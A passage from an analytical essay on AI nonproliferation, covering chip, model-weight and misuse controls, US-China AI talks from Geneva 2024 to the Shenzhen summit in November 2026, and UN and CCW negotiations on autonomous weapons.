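Sampling would be much less useful for verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, because an owner could change a drone's software the day after an inspection. A ban on use is easier to agree on than a ban on possession, but investigators would then have to work out from the wreckage of an attack whether a person had chosen the target.

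### Compute, information and AI security

Nonproliferation avoids some of these difficulties, because a power can control what leaves its own territory without letting a rival inspect its arsenal. Deterrence by sabotage would restrain only the superpowers, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose three further measures to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

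Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Governments would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and the chips could transmit their location. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to controls on uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They consider adding a location feature to chips a well-defined technical task, but expect it to be harder to enforce export controls and check that owners have scrapped old chips.

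Information security means protecting the parameters of the most advanced models from theft. Developers can repair known flaws in their computer systems fairly easily, but they have more trouble stopping an employee who steals a model for money or leaks it out of conviction. Strict security also slows research.

AI security means making the models themselves harder to misuse. Companies would train them to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers are.

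How much of this the United States can do alone differs from lever to lever.

| Lever | What Washington can do alone or with allies | What needs Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Limit exports of the best chips and trace them | Controls on Chinese-made chips and on who rents Chinese data centres |
| Information security | Protect American models | Protection of Chinese models that are not public |
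| AI security | Screen the users of American models | Screening by Chinese companies, and limits on the open-weight models they release |

The comparison with uranium is weakest after somebody has trained a model, because anyone who has the model can copy it for almost nothing, while every bomb needs its own uranium. Compute security could stop North Korea from training a frontier model without stopping it from running a downloaded one.

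AI security has a similar limit, because a terrorist banned by an American company can switch to an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one. China's cooperation would therefore help most in restricting the publication of model weights, but this would also cost Chinese companies the most.

Compute security also has a political problem. American controls on the best chips are aimed mainly at China, so the United States would be asking China to help enforce a system that treats it as a danger. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, allowed the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear weapons.

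### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions. Each country did support the other's non-binding UN resolution on AI that year.

The first agreed text came in November 2024, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes its main point, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The text included no way to verify compliance, and both governments probably found it easy to accept because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

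Terrorists and criminals got more attention after President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful AI out of the hands of non-state actors. This is very close to what we would expect from two leading powers if the argument is right, but an American official was describing an aim, and a protocol would still have to be written.

On 20 September in New York, American officials proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The talks left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent said the risks under discussion included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors (Arab 48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry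 called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. They provide for an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

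Neither passage mentions a protocol or non-state actors. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two sides did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. China's separate account of the leaders' conversation includes a promise to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This comes closer to nonproliferation, but it could refer to terrorists, fraud, or the American government.

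Trump expressed a leading power's reluctance to be inspected when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He accused China of wanting to stop American progress and put the American lead at a year or more. His own government's testers had found a shorter lead of six to eight months over individual Chinese models.

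Lonergan therefore classes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1985 they also agreed to consult each other about nuclear incidents involving terrorists. An AI channel could likewise be useful if a criminal group used a Chinese model to attack an American power grid, because Beijing could quickly deny responsibility and offer information. But the channel would not keep the group from getting the model.

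### The November talks

Bessent explained his aims more fully on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

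Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, which goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

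The two accounts don't contradict each other, but only the American one describes a military commitment. Even that is vague about how much human involvement it requires, because both a commander who approves a week of strikes and an operator who approves each target take part in the decision. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the commitment, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

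UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the exchange promised for November was due on the 27th, but neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports November military meetings on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, but says a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly amid differing views within the US administration.

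Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders promised in a joint declaration to discuss preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). That too is only a promise to talk, and Russia had protected North Korea from UN sanctions monitors two years earlier. But the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers signed a common text against nuclear proliferation, and there is no similar text for AI.

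China may also be reluctant to join anything that looks like a club of AI powers. In 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, while the United States rejected attempts to regulate AI in international bodies. The Chinese ambassador in Washington denied that the Shenzhen meeting with Putin marked a return to "major-power co-governance", according to TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model*. A government that presents itself as the champion of poorer countries would find it awkward to agree with Washington on which models those countries may have.

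### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Autonomous weapons are a better test of whether the powers will limit themselves, because governments have discussed them for more than a decade and have voted on them. In 2023 and 2024, the United States supported General Assembly resolutions expressing concern about these weapons, while Russia voted against them. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for work on an international instrument with a view to future negotiations. This time the United States voted against, as did Russia, North Korea and two other states. China abstained.

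A year later, 163 states in the same committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That number alone doesn't show how the three powers voted. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the more important decision came the following month in Geneva, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new agreement.

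Around 100 states wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia did most to obstruct the conference. Diplomats told reporters that its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November.

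The states finally agreed that a group of experts would develop an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both judgements are fair. States had never before agreed under this convention to draft such an instrument, but those that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028.

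Russia has long argued that existing international law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The United States has also relied on existing law and preferred voluntary standards and national rules to a new treaty. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its ban would cover only weapons that are lethal, operate with no human involvement throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. It would not cover a drone that hunts a particular kind of vehicle and has an off switch.

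China therefore looks more cooperative than the other two, though its definition would leave nearly all of its own weapons plans unrestricted. In late 2026 it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The statement may help draw European governments away from Washington.

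Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states banned them. The 2015 open letter gave essentially the same warning. The warning did not persuade the powers best able to mass-produce the weapons.

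### Whether the refusals refute the argument

In 2025 the United States and North Korea voted the same way, although on a simple reading of the argument the United States should support a ban and North Korea should oppose it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol. This is also surprising, because Ukraine relies on drones against a larger enemy and might have been expected to fight any restriction. It may have risked little by taking that position, since it could expect Russia to block the protocol.

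The argument has therefore been a poor predictor of how a leader behaves on autonomous weapons. It could still be right about the leader's interests if the United States would benefit from a ban that everyone obeyed but doesn't expect everyone to obey one.

The invented numbers from the first test show how much depends on that expectation. The leader ends at minus 4 if everyone has the weapon, at minus 12 if it abstains and the others build, and at 0 if nobody has the weapon. A treaty is therefore better for the leader than a race only if the chance that others secretly break it is below one in three. After the Soviet germ programme, an American official could easily think the chance is higher. But if the weapon is worth 16 to the leader instead of 10, the leader ends at plus 2 in a race and would refuse even a treaty that everyone kept.

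Doubts about verification are therefore a serious reason for refusing a treaty, but they can't fully explain the refusal. The United States supported the Biological Weapons Convention without routine inspections because it had just given up biological weapons it hardly needed. If cheating were its main concern now, we might expect it to demand inspections as a condition of any treaty. Instead, it has mostly argued that no new treaty is necessary, which suggests that it wants the weapons.

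Fear of the challenger is easier to document. Bessent argued after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The Korea Times reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told an audience in December that the United States was not trying to strangle China but did "insist on a favorable balance of power" in the region. American planners have reason to worry, because China has been willing to ban the use of some weapons while continuing to develop them. This fear fits the view that leaders race because their rivals will race anyway, though they may still wish that nobody had started.

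The influence of industry is hard to separate from ideology and military need. Trump promised in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026), and American AI companies would benefit from lighter rules. But the US vote changed between 2024 and 2025, when the administration changed, and the companies were already interested in selling to the military before then. Israel and Russia, which also opposed binding rules, produce arms but have recently been at war, and an army that expects to need a weapon soon will resist giving it up whatever its manufacturers want.

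None of these reasons explains why the United States and China have done so little about non-state actors, because keeping AI from terrorists doesn't require either country to give up a weapon. The two governments could agree that no company may publish a model that substantially helps people make biological weapons, and each could still keep such models for itself. This agreement would be the closest AI equivalent of the 1968 treaty. They would still have to agree on how to test models, but each could check whether the other was enforcing the rule, because anyone can download a published model and test it.

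Chinese companies would bear most of the costs, though, so Beijing would probably want something in return. The obvious offer is access to chips, which Washington has just restricted further. The superpowers reached their nuclear bargain only after the United States had lost any hope of keeping nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union. If AI follows the same course, an agreement will become more likely as the American lead shrinks, but by then many dangerous models may already be public.
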